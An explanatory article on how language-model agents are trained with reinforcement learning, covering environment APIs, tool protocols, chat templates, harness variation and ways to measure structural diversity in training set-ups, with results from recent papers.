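# Standardized agent interfaces, environment hubs and the structural diversity of agent training

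## How an agent, its environment and its interface fit together

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces the next ones. A language-model agent is a language model running inside a program that acts on its output. When the model writes a request to search the web, run a command or add an event to a calendar, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Developers have often trained agents to imitate recorded examples. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), describes a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a software environment and training adjusts its weights according to each attempt's score.

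Environments take effort to build, and many work only with one team's training software. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025) describes this problem from a developer's perspective. Several standards now make sharing easier. OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face, gives environments a common set of functions. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is a public registry of installable environments, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives applications a common way to find and call tools. Whether sharing changes what agents learn depends on which part of the system each standard covers and how much of it appears in the model's input.

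### The training loop

An environment consists of a task, the world in which the agent acts, and the rule that scores the result. Li and colleagues treat it as a system with a hidden state. When the agent takes an action *a*, the state changes and the agent receives a reward and an observation, which may show only part of the state. Since the agent cannot see the state directly, it chooses each action based on the history *h* of what has happened so far. Its policy, π(*a* | *h*), is the probability that it takes action *a* after history *h*. For a language model, the action is the text it writes, and the history is, in practice, the text in its context. Training changes the model's weights, and so its policy, to raise the expected total reward.

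In *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), the AI training company Turing describes a calendar environment it built for OpenEnv. The environment gives the agent more than 25 tools, including `events_list` and `events_insert`. In one small task, the agent has to book a half-hour team standup for 09:00 UTC on 10 January 2026. The training code resets the calendar to a starting state and gives the model the task. The model writes a tool call, reads the result, and repeats this as needed until it finishes or runs out of steps. One complete attempt, recorded for training, is called a rollout.

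The environment then scores the outcome by checking it with SQL queries, as Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* explains. One of Turing's examples counts the database rows that give Alice write access to Bob's project calendar; the expected count is one. A check for the standup could count events with the right title and times. Scoring is a design choice, and a sample reward function on the same page gives one point for success but subtracts a tenth of a point for creating an event, to discourage needless new entries. Booking the standup requires creating an event, so it would incur the penalty.

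A common method for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Suppose that the model tries the standup eight times, books it three times, and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then μ is 0.375 and σ about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The update makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and that of the failures less so, within a limit on how far one step can move the policy. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides almost no learning signal, a point that *HarnessBandit* (2026) uses in deciding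 which rollouts are worth collecting.

A rollout also contains much text that the model did not write, such as instructions, tool definitions and results. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) mask this text in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, so that only the model's own tokens count in the update. The masked text still shapes what the model learns, because the update raises the probability of a good calendar call *given* a particular system prompt, list of tools and way of reporting errors. If these all stay the same during training, the scores cannot show whether the agent has come to depend on them.

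### Four boundaries

The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the program between the model and the environment. Bai and colleagues divide it into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the format of observations, the management of context (what stays in the history as it grows) and the workflow the agent has to follow. *Exploring Environments Hub* instead counts the harness as part of the environment, which makes sense for a package that contains both. Treating them separately makes it possible to study the effect of changing one while keeping the other fixed.

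The standup crosses four boundaries between the training code and the model's tokens. The outermost is between the training code and the environment, and its convention is the environment API, the set of functions that start, advance and score an attempt. In OpenEnv, according to Hugging Face's *Concepts*, the code calls `reset()` to begin and `step()` to act, and each step returns an observation, a reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Each environment still defines its own format for actions. The model has no access to these functions. Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments* lists `reset`, `step`, `state` and `close` as reserved names that no tool may use, so an agent cannot, for instance, reset its own calendar by calling a tool named `reset`.

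The next boundary, between the application and the server that provides the tools, uses a tool protocol. The prominent one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's *Tools* (2026), the application sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description and input schema. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and receives content along with an error marker. The model writes a request and a client program translates it into the protocol, so the model itself sends none of these messages.

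Turing's server offers the same calendar tools at two addresses, one for OpenEnv's `step()` and one for MCP. If the harness presents the tools and their results in the same way, the model receives the same text from either address. The choice of address makes a large difference for the trainer, though. Hugging Face warns that direct calls to the MCP address bypass rewards, step counts and the end of the episode.

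The model API sits between the harness and the model. The harness sends a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, together with the tool definitions. It gets back ordinary text or a structured tool call. The model's actual input differs from this request. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's API constructs a special system prompt from the developer's tool definitions. Anthropic's *implement tool use* outlines the order of that prompt as formatting instructions, tool definitions and then the developer's own system prompt.

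The last conversion, from messages to tokens, uses a chat template, which combines messages, tool definitions and tool calls into the one sequence that the model reads and continues. Templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B that mark the user's turn differently, and using the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. A template can also remove text. The standard template for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, drops the model's earlier reasoning from the history, so the training described in *Exploring Environments Hub* needed a modified version that keeps it.

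### One tool call as the model sees it

The table shows how the Qwen3 template, as documented in Qwen's *核心概念* ("core concepts"), formats the standup task. The task wording, harness instruction and result are illustrative, but the call uses the arguments from Turing's example.

| Part of the text | Where the content comes from | Boundary that gives it its form |
|---|---|---|
| "You may call one or more functions to assist with the user query." | The template itself | Chat template |
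| "Check for conflicts before you book." | The harness's system prompt | Model API (a system message), then chat template |
| `"name": "events_insert"`, a short description, and a schema for `calendarId`, `summary`, `start` and `end` | The calendar server | Tool protocol for the fields; chat template for the tags around them |
| "Book a 30-minute team standup at 09:00 UTC on 10 January 2026." | The environment's task | Model API (a user message), then chat template |
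| `{"name": "events_insert", "arguments": {"summary": "Team Standup", "calendarId": "primary", …}}`, with the start and end times where the dots stand | The model | Chat template for the outer shape; the tool's schema for the arguments |
| "Event created: Team Standup" | The calendar server, perhaps after the harness has shortened it | Tool protocol for the content; chat template, which presents it as a special user message |

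Nothing in the table comes from the environment API, because the reward and the end-of-episode flag go to the training code and the template has no slot for them.

When gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, are connected to the same calendar server, most of the form changes. According to OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, on which the company trained these models, each JSON schema becomes a TypeScript-style type definition. A call has its address, `functions.events_insert`, in the message header and only the arguments in the body. The result comes back under the tool's name instead of the user's role. Most developers never see this format because the service that runs the model does the conversion. If the service gets the format wrong, function calling gets worse at the least, according to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*.

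A standard can govern one boundary without appearing in the model's text. Two environments with identical `reset()` and `step()` functions may require quite different actions from the agent, and two models connected to one MCP server read different descriptions of the same tool. MCP tool names, descriptions and parameter names usually do appear in the model's text, but the `tools/list` and `tools/call` messages do not.

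Conversely, a model may be given one uniform format even though no standard requires it. The example in Hugging Face's *Tool use* runs Hermes 2 Pro, a Nous Research model built on Meta's Llama 3. It writes a tool call as a JSON object with a name and arguments, between the same tags that Qwen3 uses. Different organizations trained the two models, which share this format by convention. Qwen's *Function Calling* only recommends the Hermes style for best performance, and describes function calling as essentially prompt engineering.

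The number of protocols or environments is therefore a poor measure of how varied an agent's training was. A thousand tool servers behind one harness and one template can cover a thousand subjects while giving the agent only one way to make requests. Structural diversity is variety in how an agent observes, acts, keeps its history, finishes and receives its score.

### Unseen environments and unseen harnesses

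An agent generalizes to an unseen environment when it succeeds at tasks or in worlds that its training did not include. To test this alone, an experimenter keeps the harness fixed. For example, the calendar agent might move on to expense reports, with tools presented and results reported as before. To test generalization to an unseen harness, the experimenter keeps the standup and the calendar the same but changes the harness, so that the tools have other names, old messages are compressed, or the agent must write a plan before its first call. In *HarnessBandit*, the same task can run under OpenClaw, Codex or Gemini CLI, three agent programs with different prompts, tools and control loops.

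A held-out harness is one used to test an agent but not to train it. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves on a single attempt. Bai and colleagues made three versions of each of their five harness parts, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these and tested on 18 others, averaging pass@1 over three runs. Together, the training harnesses contain every version of every part and every pairing of versions from two different parts, so a held-out harness is new only in how it combines them. Their test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is stricter because that harness is not among the 243.

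Early results show why the two kinds of generalization need separate tests. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5–57.9% of software tasks in the harness they were trained in, but only 19.0–28.0% in the other one. Each harness was used to train one model and was unfamiliar to another, so a difference in difficulty between the harnesses cannot by itself explain the drop. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training in a harness called ZeroClaw raised pass@1 by 13.5 points in that harness and by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses the model had never seen. The findings are compatible because *Orchard* compares a trained model's performance across harnesses, while *OpenForgeRL* compares performance before and after training. Training can improve a model's performance in unfamiliar harnesses even if much of the gain is limited to the harness it was trained in.

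The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the worry that a model will learn to solve the task only under one harness's conventions. A shared standard could make this harmless if people then use the agent under the same conventions. But it could also strengthen the model's dependence on those conventions by removing the variety that would have exposed it.

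## What structural diversity is and how to measure it

Structural diversity is variety in how an agent works and is scored, while content diversity is variety in what the agent is asked to do and the subject matter of its tasks. As a rough test, a change is structural if a developer could make it to every task in the library without altering what the agent is asked to do. For example, having the agent write its tool calls in Python instead of JSON is a structural change because it works for tasks about either calendars or expense reports. Replacing calendars with expense reports changes the content.

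A count of environments measures neither, since two thousand environments might be near copies of one another. But a trainer who runs a single calendar environment through many harnesses gets structurally diverse training.

*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in another sense. It calls tasks structurally diverse when they draw on many tools in many combinations and need different patterns of use, such as looking up a number and then calculating with it. Most of that variety is in what the tasks require, and the agent writes its calls in one format, OpenAI's function calling, throughout training.

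### Borderline cases

Suppose the calendar server renames `events_insert` to `add_entry`, or to a meaningless code. The standup, the calendar and the check on the result stay the same, so the difference is structural, though small. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests this kind of change on agents trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means imitating recorded attempts. The test replaces action names with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but doesn't change what the actions do, the tasks or the observations. Each action also keeps its detailed description, so an agent that reads the descriptions still has the information it needs.

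Two games that share a text format are harder to classify, because they can still differ in structure. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in five environments that all use the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes its reasoning and an action, then reads the reply. Two of the five, BabyAI, a grid world, and TextCraft, a game about crafting items in Minecraft, differ in both content and structure. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and gives graded rewards, while TextCraft provides no list, validates actions strictly and rewards only success.

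That hidden difference may matter. After training on BabyAI, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent having learned to depend on the list of valid actions. That can't be the full explanation, because their 3-billion-parameter model went through the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

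Changing only the stopping rule is a structural change too. One harness might end an attempt as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the agent to call a tool named `complete_task`. An agent used to the first rule could book the standup correctly but never signal that it had finished. Changing the step limit is also a structural change. Xi and colleagues allowed 5 turns when training on SearchQA, a question-answering environment with a search engine, and 30 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In testing, they allowed 20 turns in every environment.

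Finally, a trainer could score the standup with a database query or with a judge model, a language model that grades attempts. The agent reads the same text during the attempt with either scorer. The choice affects the model only through the training update, and only when the two scorers would give different rewards. A judge model may also grade the same attempt differently each time. *Agent World Model* (2026) had three judge models grade 100 attempts five times each. On its strictest scale, which had four grades, pairwise agreement between a judge's repeated grades was 91.2% for GPT-5.1 and 82.7% for Qwen3.5. Scoring is part of the structure under the definition above, but comparing prompts, tool lists or transcripts would not reveal a difference in scorers.

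### A space of harnesses

To measure structural diversity, one needs a list of the ways in which two training set-ups can differ. The five harness parts that Bai and colleagues distinguish provide one. They write the set of possible harnesses as

*H* = *S* × *T* × *O* × *C* × *W*

where each letter stands for the available versions of one component. A harness is one choice from each set. Their versions show how wide the variation is:

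| Component | Base version | Variant I | Variant II |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, system prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules within a description of a software product | The same rules within a story that gives the agent a role |
| *T*, tool interface | Ordinary names, such as `execute_bash` | Related names, plus decoy tools that do nothing | Meaningless names, plus decoy tools |
| *O*, observation | Raw tool output | Output with simulated server details | Output with XML-style details, such as exit code and duration |
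| *C*, context management | Full history | Summary of older turns; the last five stay | Summary in a separate file; the last three turns stay |
| *W*, workflow | No set procedure | Plan before acting | Plan first, then check progress every three steps |

The Hamming distance between two harnesses is the number of components on which they differ. If one calendar harness uses the base version of every component, and another differs only in giving the tools meaningless names and requiring a plan, their distance is 2. The distance can range from 0 to 5.

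Bai and colleagues deliberately left the environment out of the space so they could vary the harness while keeping the task and the world the same. This is sensible for an experiment, but it makes the space an incomplete description of a training library, because the five components don't change how the world responds to an action or how the environment rewards the result.

Harness distance doesn't account for tool dependencies. One calendar server might accept a colleague's name when the agent shares a calendar, while another might require an ID that the agent has to look up with a different tool first. Harness distance also omits the dynamics of the world, such as whether the agent can restore a deleted event or whether other people edit the calendar while it works. It leaves out episode rules, such as the step limit, and the type of reward, which may be graded or all-or-nothing and may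 come after every step or only at the end. A library could vary widely in all these respects and still have a harness distance of 0 between any two of its environments.

The list could also include the five properties Xi and colleagues use to describe their environments: whether rewards are dense, whether action validation is strict, whether the agent sees a list of valid actions, whether it needs world knowledge, and whether observations are structured. But two environments can match on all five and still not be interchangeable. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five, yet training the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld raised its ALFWorld score by 65.44 points and its TextCraft score by only 2.50.

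### A worked measurement

If all 2,500 environments in a library run through one harness, the harness distance between every pair is 0. The mean is therefore also 0, however varied the environments' subjects are.

Now take 18 harnesses drawn from five components with three values each, and balanced so that each value of each component occurs in six of them. There are 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. For any one component, the six harnesses that share a value form 15 pairs, so 45 pairs agree across the three values and the other 108 differ. The mean distance is therefore

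5 × 108/153 ≈ 3.53

out of a possible 5. Only the balance matters to this calculation. The 18 harnesses on which Bai and colleagues trained and the different 18 on which they tested both have this balance, and so have the same mean distance.

Entropy measures how many harnesses there are, not how much they differ. If a trainer uses *n* harnesses equally often, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, or about 4.2 bits for 18 harnesses and 7.9 for all 243.

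The Vendi score combines number and similarity. It estimates how many effectively distinct items a collection contains. *SPADE* (2026), a method that generates environments as training proceeds, uses it to track their semantic diversity, which stayed at its ceiling for all 400 training steps. The calculation starts from a matrix *K* of similarities between *n* items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

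exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It equals 1 when all *n* items are identical and *n* when no two have anything in common. For harnesses, a natural measure of similarity between two of them is the share of components that are the same in both.

| Training set | Mean distance | Entropy (bits) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 environments, one harness | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three harnesses with no value in common | 5 | 1.6 | 3 |
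| 18 balanced harnesses | 3.53 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| All 243 harnesses | 3.35 | 7.9 | 8.8 |

Which set is the most diverse depends on the measure. Mean distance is highest for the three harnesses, because adding a fourth would force some values to repeat. Entropy is highest for all 243. The 18 and the 243 tie on the Vendi score because both sets contain every pairing of values from two components equally often, so in each case the nonzero eigenvalues of *K*/*n* are one of 1/3 and ten of 1/15.

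When Bai and colleagues trained a model on each of these three multi-harness sets with the same budget, the set of 18 gave the best results on unfamiliar harnesses. Choosing a set by mean distance or entropy would not have led to this one. The Vendi score at least separates it from the set of three, but one such comparison is far too little to validate the score.

### Why equal distances can have unequal effects

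All these figures depend on a hand-picked list of components. Both variants of the tool interface in Bai and colleagues' space rename the tools and add decoys. If names and decoys were separate components, two harnesses that now differ only in the tool interface, one component out of five, would differ on two out of six without any change to the harnesses themselves.

The Hamming distance also gives every component the same weight. Adding an exit code to each tool result counts as 1, and so does replacing every tool name with a meaningless one. Yet a model may ignore the exit code but fail to find the right tool without a helpful name. A library could therefore score high by varying only details that its model already ignores.

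The choice of training harness matters as well as the number of harnesses, so results can be quite different even when the distance is 0. Bai and colleagues trained four copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each in a different fixed harness. The copies' average pass@1 in Claude Code ranged from 28.57% to 36.11%.

One remedy would be to weight each component by how much success drops when only that component changes. The distance would then be specific to one model at one stage of training, and the trainer would have to estimate it again as the model learned to handle the changes. It might also depend on the training method. In *AutoEnv* (2025), supervised fine-tuning had the best average among five methods across six varied environments, but other methods beat it in some of them.

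### Measures tested on unseen tasks

Little research has examined how to evaluate environment diversity, according to Li and colleagues. Many measures compare the text of environments. *Agent World Model*, for instance, checks 1,000 generated environments for similar meaning and similar code, and finds no pair with duplicate function structure. This is useful evidence against near copies, but an environment's code does not necessarily show how a harness will present it to the agent. A few projects have also tested whether the diversity they measure is associated with better performance on tasks or environments outside the training set.

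The largest test comes from Szot and colleagues at Apple, who trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 generated tasks. They varied the number of apps *A*, the tasks per app *T*, the starting databases per task *S*, and the amount of data *D* in each database, much of it irrelevant to the task. Their formula predicts a normalized score, on which 0 is the model before training and 1 the best result observed:

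*P* = σ(*c*₀ + *c*_A log₂(*A·S·D*)) × σ(*b*₀ + *b*_T log₂ *T*)^ν

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the remaining constants are fitted to the data. The left-hand factor sets a ceiling that rises with the variety of apps and data, and the right-hand factor describes how additional tasks bring the model closer to that ceiling. Szot and colleagues kept the training runs with the most computation out of the fit. On those runs, the formula's average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

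The best amount of variety depended on the number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps gave the best results with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks onwards. Larger models benefited less from variety. With 32,768 tasks in both cases, a more varied mixture raised success on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, from 38.4% to 45.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 73.8% to 74.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model.

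This is strong evidence for the value of *content* diversity. But in all 849 cases the agent learned from attempts in which it wrote Python, received results as JSON and found its tools through the same small set of discovery functions, so the formula can't predict the effect of varying those conventions.

Chen and colleagues compared 12,000 training tasks, whose tools came from up to four specialist domains, with as many as 48,000 research tasks that used only web search and browsing. The smaller, more varied set gave better results on unseen benchmarks. *Beyond Quantity* (2026) likewise finds that coding agents reach a higher performance ceiling when trained on more diverse recorded attempts than when trained on more attempts. It is less clear which kind of variety helps. Chen and colleagues also compared their dataset with another of the same size. Theirs had 373 tools instead of 2, 46,398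 toolsets instead of 1, and about 20 times as many distinct sequences of tool calls. Because all three rose together, the rise in average score from 22.51 to 32.15 can't be attributed to any one of them.

One of their benchmarks does change the interface. MedAgentBench, a set of tasks on medical records, requires HTTP requests instead of OpenAI-style function calls, and training raised success there from 38.4% to 57.3%. So an agent can improve under a protocol it wasn't trained on. But the result doesn't show how much training on a single format limited the improvement, because there was no second model trained on several protocols for comparison.

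Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, bring the learner into the measurement. They study agents that receive images as well as text. A language model first breaks recorded attempts into abilities, such as identifying a target's position, to build a profile of each environment. Their method then adds environments one at a time, and at each step picks the one with the greatest gain:

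gain = new abilities covered − redundancy − conflict

Redundancy is an environment's similarity to one already in the set. The conflict penalty applies when an environment's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights, points against the gradient of an environment already chosen.

The method selected 30 environments. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on them solved 21.0% of single-turn tasks in 30 other environments that no model had trained on. The score was 17.6% after training on all 170 available environments and 17.9% after training on 30 random ones, while the untrained model solved 13.8%. Every run used 7,680 training samples, so the full pool had only about 45 per environment, compared with 256 for each set of 30. That helps to explain why the full pool did worse than the selected 30, but not why the selected 30 beat the random 30. The conflict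 term mattered most. Without it, the average relative gain over the untrained model on unseen environments fell from 40.3% to 2.8%.

Conflict also depends on how the agent observes the world. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the images with text descriptions but kept the task logic the same, training on a mixture of environments reduced performance by 1.3% relative to training on each one separately. With images, the reduction was 10.7%. A measure based only on task logic would give both versions the same score.

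Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, study the properties of single environments instead of the variety within a set. They trained models in one of four environments and tested them in the others. Performance in the other environments held up best when the training environment had long state descriptions and required long, difficult plans. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved more ability in a simulated science laboratory than training on the household chores of ALFWorld. Four environments are too few to establish a firm correlation, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

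They also ran an experiment that comes close to varying structure on purpose. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the agent's observations while keeping the goals, actions and rewards the same. For a model trained on WebShop after a supervised warm-up, average success in the three other environments was 17.7% with the extra text and 13.3% without it. Before the WebShop training it had been 18.0%, so the extra text prevented nearly all of the loss. The gains were much smaller when the training environment was ALFWorld (16.8% to 17.9%) or Sokoban (22.3% to 23.6%).

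## Environment APIs and environment hubs

Few teams build every environment they train on. Many use public libraries, so part of the structure of their training comes from choices the libraries' designers made for all users. Some of these choices were made before language-model agents existed.

### Gym and its assumptions

OpenAI released Gym, a Python library of reinforcement learning environments, in 2016. In CartPole, one of its simplest environments, the agent has to keep a pole balanced on top of a cart. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) uses CartPole as its textbook example. At each step, the agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), pushes the cart left or right, and earns a reward of 1 if the pole stays up.

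All Gym environments work through the same two functions, `reset()` and `step()`. In Gymnasium, the successor that the Farama Foundation maintains, a step looks like this:

```
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

The `terminated` flag is true when the task has ended, for instance because the pole has fallen. The `truncated` flag is true when the episode reaches an outside limit, such as 500 steps in the current version of CartPole. Gym originally used a single flag, `done`, for both. The difference matters to algorithms that estimate future rewards, because the agent can get no more reward after the pole falls, but would have got more if the episode had not been cut off at step 500 with the pole still upright.

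Each environment also declares its action and observation spaces. CartPole declares two discrete actions and an observation vector of four real numbers. A training program can read these declarations and build a neural network with four inputs and two outputs. The API therefore helps determine the shape of the model, and the numbers that `step()` returns often go straight into the network.

The convention assumes that experience comes in episodes and that the training code can start a new one at any time. It also assumes that the environment stays unchanged while the agent decides, that every step yields a single number as its reward, and that the rules and rewards stay the same over time. Prolific's *RL environments for agentic AI* links the last assumption to many failures in deployment, where APIs and business rules keep changing. A live office calendar violates most of these assumptions.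 For example, colleagues edit it while the agent is deciding, and nobody can reset it to an earlier state for another attempt.

Environments for language models have kept the functions, but the declared spaces have lost most of their use. If an action is a string of text, its declared type gives the training code almost no information about which actions are sensible. The agent has to learn that from its instructions, the list of tools and the replies it gets.

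### OpenEnv

Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv on 23 October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) explains that an environment should contain exactly the tools, credentials and other resources that a task needs. Developers should be able to train and deploy an agent in the same environment.

The functions follow Gymnasium's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two that Gym's basic loop does not need: `state()`, which returns the episode's ID, the step count and any environment-specific details, and `close()`, which stops containers and closes connections. Each environment has its own typed Python classes for actions and observations, such as the coding environment's `CodeAction`, instead of numerical spaces.

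Training code needs expensive GPUs, but most environments don't. OpenEnv therefore packages each environment in a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it depends on, and runs it as a server that the trainer contacts over HTTP or WebSocket. A single training step can require many copies. Kolavi and colleagues give the example of 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, which requires 512 copies at once. They report a benchmark in which an eight-core machine handled 2,048 simultaneous OpenEnv sessions and Hugging Face's free hosting handled 128, enough for eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The benchmark measured the server, and environments that run demanding code will usually hit other limits first.

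An OpenEnv server can offer its MCP tools in two modes. In simulation mode, which OpenEnv's *Simulation vs Production Mode* recommends for training and evaluation, the training code controls the episode, and every tool call passes through `step()`. To book the standup, the training code would wrap the model's request in a `CallToolAction` object and receive the result and any reward. In production mode, the server removes the `/reset`, `/step` and `/state` addresses, and clients call the tools directly over MCP. The server keeps the WebSocket address, `/ws`, which can still control episodes, so operators must prevent agents from reaching it.

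The tools can differ between the modes. In OpenEnv's example, an environment has a `score_candidate` tool only in simulation and a `lookup_docs` tool only in production. An agent trained in that environment's simulation mode would have different tools in production. OpenEnv also describes its adoption of MCP as still in progress.

In June 2026 OpenEnv came under the oversight of a committee. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) names its first nine members: Meta-PyTorch, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Mercor and Fleet AI. A later list, in OpenEnv's *Agentic Execution Environments*, adds Microsoft and RadixArk. The project is still experimental, and its APIs may change.

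Committee members Nvidia and Prime Intellect have their own environment libraries, which might look like competing standards. Hugging Face presents OpenEnv as a layer underneath those libraries. Its June announcement also narrowed the project's scope. A month earlier, Kolavi and colleagues had listed a built-in system for composing rewards among OpenEnv's features. Hugging Face now wants other libraries to handle rewards, scoring rubrics and training logic, and OpenEnv to cover how developers publish, deploy and connect to environments. Two environments can therefore comply with the standard but score the same behavior in opposite ways.

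According to Hugging Face, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to use their own harnesses, whereas open-source developers combine any model with any harness. Part of the motive for OpenEnv was to give open models similar training. Its backers hope that a common connection between harness, environment and trainer will make this possible.

### The Environments Hub and verifiers

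Prime Intellect, which sells computing and training services, opened the Environments Hub on 27 August 2025, two months before OpenEnv. Startups were building environments to sell exclusively to a few large laboratories, and Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) warned that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. More than 30 researchers and companies contributed to the hub during a week of private testing.

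There was an engineering reason too. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a Prime Intellect model, many training frameworks keep environments in subfolders of the training code. Outside contributors then have to find their way around the whole codebase to add a task, and researchers have trouble comparing versions of an environment. On the Hub, each environment is a separate Python package with its own version number and list of dependencies.

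The packages use Prime Intellect's open-source library, verifiers. In the library's original design, an environment combines a dataset, a harness and scoring rules. Prime Intellect argues that training environments and agent benchmarks are basically the same thing, because both consist of these parts. Every package has a `load_environment()` function that returns the environment, so a trainer can install and start any package the same way, regardless of who wrote it.

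Prime Intellect's *Environments*, the guide for environment authors, shows that parts of a package's code become part of the model's prompt. Authors write each tool as a Python function. The library takes the tool's name from the function's name, the parameter types from its type hints, and the description from its docstring, the explanatory text at the top of the function. Editing the docstring therefore changes the prompt. Authors can also hide an argument, such as a session ID, from the model and have the environment fill it in.

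In a standard tool environment, an attempt ends when the model replies without calling a tool or reaches the turn limit. Each scoring function *f*ₖ then returns a number, and the library adds them up with weights *w*ₖ:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ

One example in the guide gives a weight of 1 to the share of required keywords in the answer and 0.1 to a score for brevity. A short answer with half the keywords would earn 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6.

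In July 2026 Prime Intellect released a preview of a new design, v1, that splits the package into a taskset, a harness and a runtime. According to Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, the taskset contains the data, tools and scoring, and the runtime is where the harness runs, such as a Docker container or a remote sandbox. Any taskset can run in any compatible harness, including finished products such as Codex. The library intercepts these products' requests to the model. Prime Intellect also says that the library installs a taskset's own tools in the harness as MCP servers.

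This matters for structural diversity because the original design tied each dataset to a harness. Running 100 datasets in four harnesses could have required up to 400 packages. Under v1 it takes 100 tasksets and four harnesses, and the trainer switches between them by editing a configuration file. Varying the harness now takes much less work, but a trainer still has to decide to do it. Prime Intellect's example training run for v1 uses one taskset and one custom harness.

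Older packages don't benefit automatically. Prime Intellect has moved its internal environments to v1 and frozen the old code, which it intends to remove, but community packages keep their original harnesses until somebody converts them.

### NeMo Gym

NVIDIA's NeMo Gym separates similar parts by running them as different servers. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes four:

- The model server gives every model the same API, OpenAI's Responses API.
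- The agent server runs the harness.
- The resources server manages the environment's tools and state, and scores the result.
- The environment server tells the others when to act.

For the standup, the environment server would first have the resources server prepare a calendar. It would then activate the agent, which calls the model and the tools until it decides the task is complete. Finally, it would close the agent's session and have the resources server inspect the calendar and return a reward.

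Both the harness and the environment can supply tools. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has its own tools for editing files and using a terminal, and it can use them in the same task as tools from the environment, such as a database query. Swapping the harness may therefore change part of the tool list as well as the prompt and the workflow. NVIDIA used NeMo Gym in the post-training of its Nemotron-3-Nano model.

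### What the training code sees and what the model sees

Kolavi and colleagues built the same environment in six frameworks: OpenEnv, verifiers, NeMo Gym, SkyRL Gym, GEM and the Open Reward Standard (ORS). In all six, the model got a list of named tools with descriptions and typed parameters, called one, and read the result. The frameworks differed mostly in things the model doesn't see. ORS attaches a reward to every tool result, while NeMo Gym scores the finished attempt. OpenEnv signals the end of an attempt with a `done` flag, and verifiers uses stop conditions, which environment authors can write themselves.

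Even the timing of rewards may have no effect on training. Suppose one version of the standup gives a reward of 0.25 for checking conflicts and 0.75 for the booking, each as it happens, and another gives the same rewards at the end. A trainer that uses GRPO and sums each attempt's rewards will calculate the same advantages for both. The timing does matter when the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

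The table sets out what each system fixes, and what its examples offer to an author in a hurry.

| System | Fixed for the training code | Fixed for the model | Found in examples and defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium | `reset()`, `step()`, declared spaces, a reward at each step | The form of observations and actions, separately for each environment | CartPole, with a reward of 1 per step and a time limit |
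| OpenEnv | `reset()`, `step()`, `state()`, a container, HTTP or WebSocket | Very little, apart from a few reserved tool names | MCP tools, with one call per step |
| verifiers, original design | `load_environment()`, a dataset of prompts, one total reward per attempt | A history of chat messages; the rest depends on the package | Ten turns; stop at the first reply without a tool call |
| verifiers v1 | Interfaces for tasksets, harnesses and runtimes; one format for recorded attempts | Nothing across all harnesses | A loop with a system prompt and tools; 100 turns |
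| NeMo Gym | Task format, order of calls between servers, a reward after the agent finishes | Nothing across all harnesses | A simple tool-calling agent with multiple-choice questions |

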